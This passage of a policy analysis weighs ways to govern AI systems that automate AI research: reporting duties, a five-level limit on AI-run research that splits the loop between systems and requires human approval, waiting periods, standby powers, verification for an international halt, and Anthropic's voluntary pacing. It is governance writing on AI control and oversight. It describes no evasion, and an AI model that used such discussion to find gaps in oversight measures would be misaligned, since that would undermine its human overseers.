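- how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems design and how much to experiments that people design
- how often people review the AI systems' work
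- how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones

The institute wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily and would make only information about risk management compulsory. That may be too weak, because Anthropic removed much of the same kind of information from METR's public assessment. Confidential reports to the government would reveal less to competitors.

Reports could give officials earlier warning, though they would not slow AI development. Little would be lost by requiring them if AI-run research disappoints. They would not reveal a new learning method discovered outside the companies that report.

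### Limits on AI-run research

Rules that limit AI-run research need a way to separate ordinary use of AI from a loop that runs without people. An article from the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer*, republished as Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself"), proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research tasks | No extra limits |
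| 2 | Optimises towards a goal that people have fixed | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes the design | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Completes the whole loop | No unsupervised development; international review of every experiment |

The article also proposes dividing the loop between separate systems, so that no single AI system could design a successor, judge whether it was better and deploy it. People would have to approve every major change. The scheme applies regardless of compute and doesn't require predicting which discovery the AI will make. A company could still dispute its level, since research moves gradually from one level to the next, and a licence at level 4 would require an agency able to judge the application.

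Amodei proposes to slow the loop by barring any model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model before it influenced its successors.

A fixed wait sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's proof rules out a vertical asymptote, though progress could still be extremely fast.

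Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait. The wait would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumed that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. A real rule would probably apply only to larger steps, and a company could try to divide a large step into several small ones.

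In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The earlier equation for research progress gives a similar result. With one-month training runs, a thousandfold gain in efficiency took about 12 months. If a new run starts every month and each finished model must also wait 60 days, the same gain takes about 16 months. Both calculations give a delay of about four months, which is partly luck because they have different end points, but both suggest that waiting periods of this length would slow a fast transition without stopping it. A government could use its existing powers within four months, but it could not pass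 most new laws in that time.

### Standby powers and expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Secretary a standby power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies.

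Such a power does not depend on compute or a particular algorithm, so it could apply to any of the three routes. It places almost no burden on AI companies until the government uses it. Unlike the export controls the government used against Anthropic in June, a power written for AI could cover internal use by American employees.

The word "imminent" could still keep officials from acting in time. A model that excels at AI research may pose no immediate danger to 50 people, yet it could help build one that does. A standby power meant for the start of a transition would therefore have to cover dangerous research before a dangerous product exists. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but he expects its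 decisions to remain contested because nobody can yet assess the risks well.

Officials also need preparation before they can use the power well. After the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and rules for licensing independent auditors. Even a year-long transition that began the day the president signed the bill could be half over before these rules existed. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI and has previously proposed a staff of 184. The government has to pay for these specialists every year, even if officials never use the power.

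Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, guard against the opposite danger, that a bad rule will last. In the break-even example with no upfront cost, an early rule with a 20% chance of blocking a better one needed about a 21% chance of a fast transition to justify it. When the chance of blocking a better rule fell to 5%, the rule needed only about a 6% chance of a fast transition. An expiry date is one way to make blocking less likely. A review clause is weaker because it requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force if they do nothing.

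The June House draft would have used a time limit differently. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would stop states from enforcing certain AI laws of their own for three years. This preemption would be temporary, but it could last through the whole transition. If Congress passed such a bill in early 2027, preemption would last until 2030, while several forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. Legislators could reduce this risk by ending preemption early if a capability trigger were met.

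Letting a safety rule expire can also be dangerous. A rule that expired after three years without a breakthrough would not be in force if one came in the fourth. Ordinary reporting duties and emergency powers impose little burden, so they need an early expiry date less than restrictions on research do.

### An international halt

Barnett examines a plan for restraint from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research until developers could build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing AI systems.

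Each government would need to trust that the others were complying with the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later, a chip could help to prove its location by replying to servers around the world, since the time its reply takes limits how far away it can be. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

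Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could repeat some of it on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. Another method limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive text. If inspectors allowed fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside, the group could still run a model but would be much less useful for a large training run.

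Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart still think countries could verify many agreements soon if they allowed enough access, because physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under their nuclear arms treaties despite deep mistrust. But inspectors may not get into military data centres. Developers may also learn to split one training run across many small sites, which would force governments to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

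The limit on training could keep up with steady gains if governments kept lowering it, but a sufficiently efficient learning method could stay below it, so the treaty also restricts research. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government would have trouble recruiting many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Interviews would become much less useful once AI systems did the research.

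These restrictions also threaten scientific freedom more than any other measure considered here. Researchers who improve general learning methods often work on mathematics or small models that pose no obvious danger, and their results could also help medicine. To ban publishing or even investigating such methods, officials would have to judge which ideas might eventually weaken a compute limit. Barnett wants the ban to be narrow, but does not define its scope.

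A halt would also have large drawbacks, because people would give up whatever benefits more advanced AI might bring during that time, and its length would be unknown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he values those benefits, believes developers can build AI safely, and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so some international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed.

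Governments can prepare for a treaty without committing to a halt. Barnett recommends that they find existing stocks of chips and require new chips to report their locations. The Institute for Progress, which does not think automation yet justifies slowing AI, also wants the United States to build test sites for verification technology and a data centre whose work outsiders can fully check. Its researchers and Barnett disagree about how likely governments are to need a halt, but both want this technology ready before a crisis.

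### Voluntary pacing

Companies can slow down without a law. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach. He added that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

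On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

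The delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it has much less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can use any new discoveries.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will try a shorter version of his waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research that improves the capabilities of future models. The AI Futures Project expects this pause to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic continues it throughout the transition. Its median estimates are that the pause would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly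 all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock found a delay of 37 days for superintelligence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei as offering to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the actual delay could be shorter because research with older models continues.

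A voluntary wait still has some value. Anthropic can begin at once, and the experiment may show how to tell whether a model has helped with capabilities research, which would also be necessary to enforce a legal waiting period. But the company can end the experiment whenever it likes, and its rivals have not promised to wait. A developer that waits alone falls behind the others, which is the prisoner's dilemma in Conitzer's game. A law could remove that disadvantage among American companies, but not between them and Chinese companies.

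The table compares the designs. A rule is cheap while idle if it costs little in the years before a breakthrough.

| Design | Steady gains | New learning method | AI-run research | Cheap while idle? | Depends on large compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Works if regulators keep lowering it | Fails if training needs few chips | Covers large new models but not the research | Yes | Yes |
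| Rules for large developers | Work | Miss small groups | Work while large companies lead | Mostly | Only if the law also has a compute test |
| Capability trigger | Works if tests are reliable | Works only if someone tests the model | Works if outsiders can measure it | Yes | No |
| Reports on AI-run research | Give some warning | Miss outside discoveries | Give early warning | Yes | No |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Has little effect | Has little effect | Delays it by months | No, it slows current research | No |
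| Standby power | Works if officials act in time | Works only if officials find the developer | Works if it covers internal use | Yes, apart from staff | No |
| International halt | Works if the limit keeps falling | Relies on research restrictions | Works if inspectors can detect it | No, though preparing for it is cheaper | Yes, except for research restrictions |
| Voluntary pacing | Has little effect | Covers only companies that take part | Delays it by weeks at current lengths | Yes, at current lengths | No |
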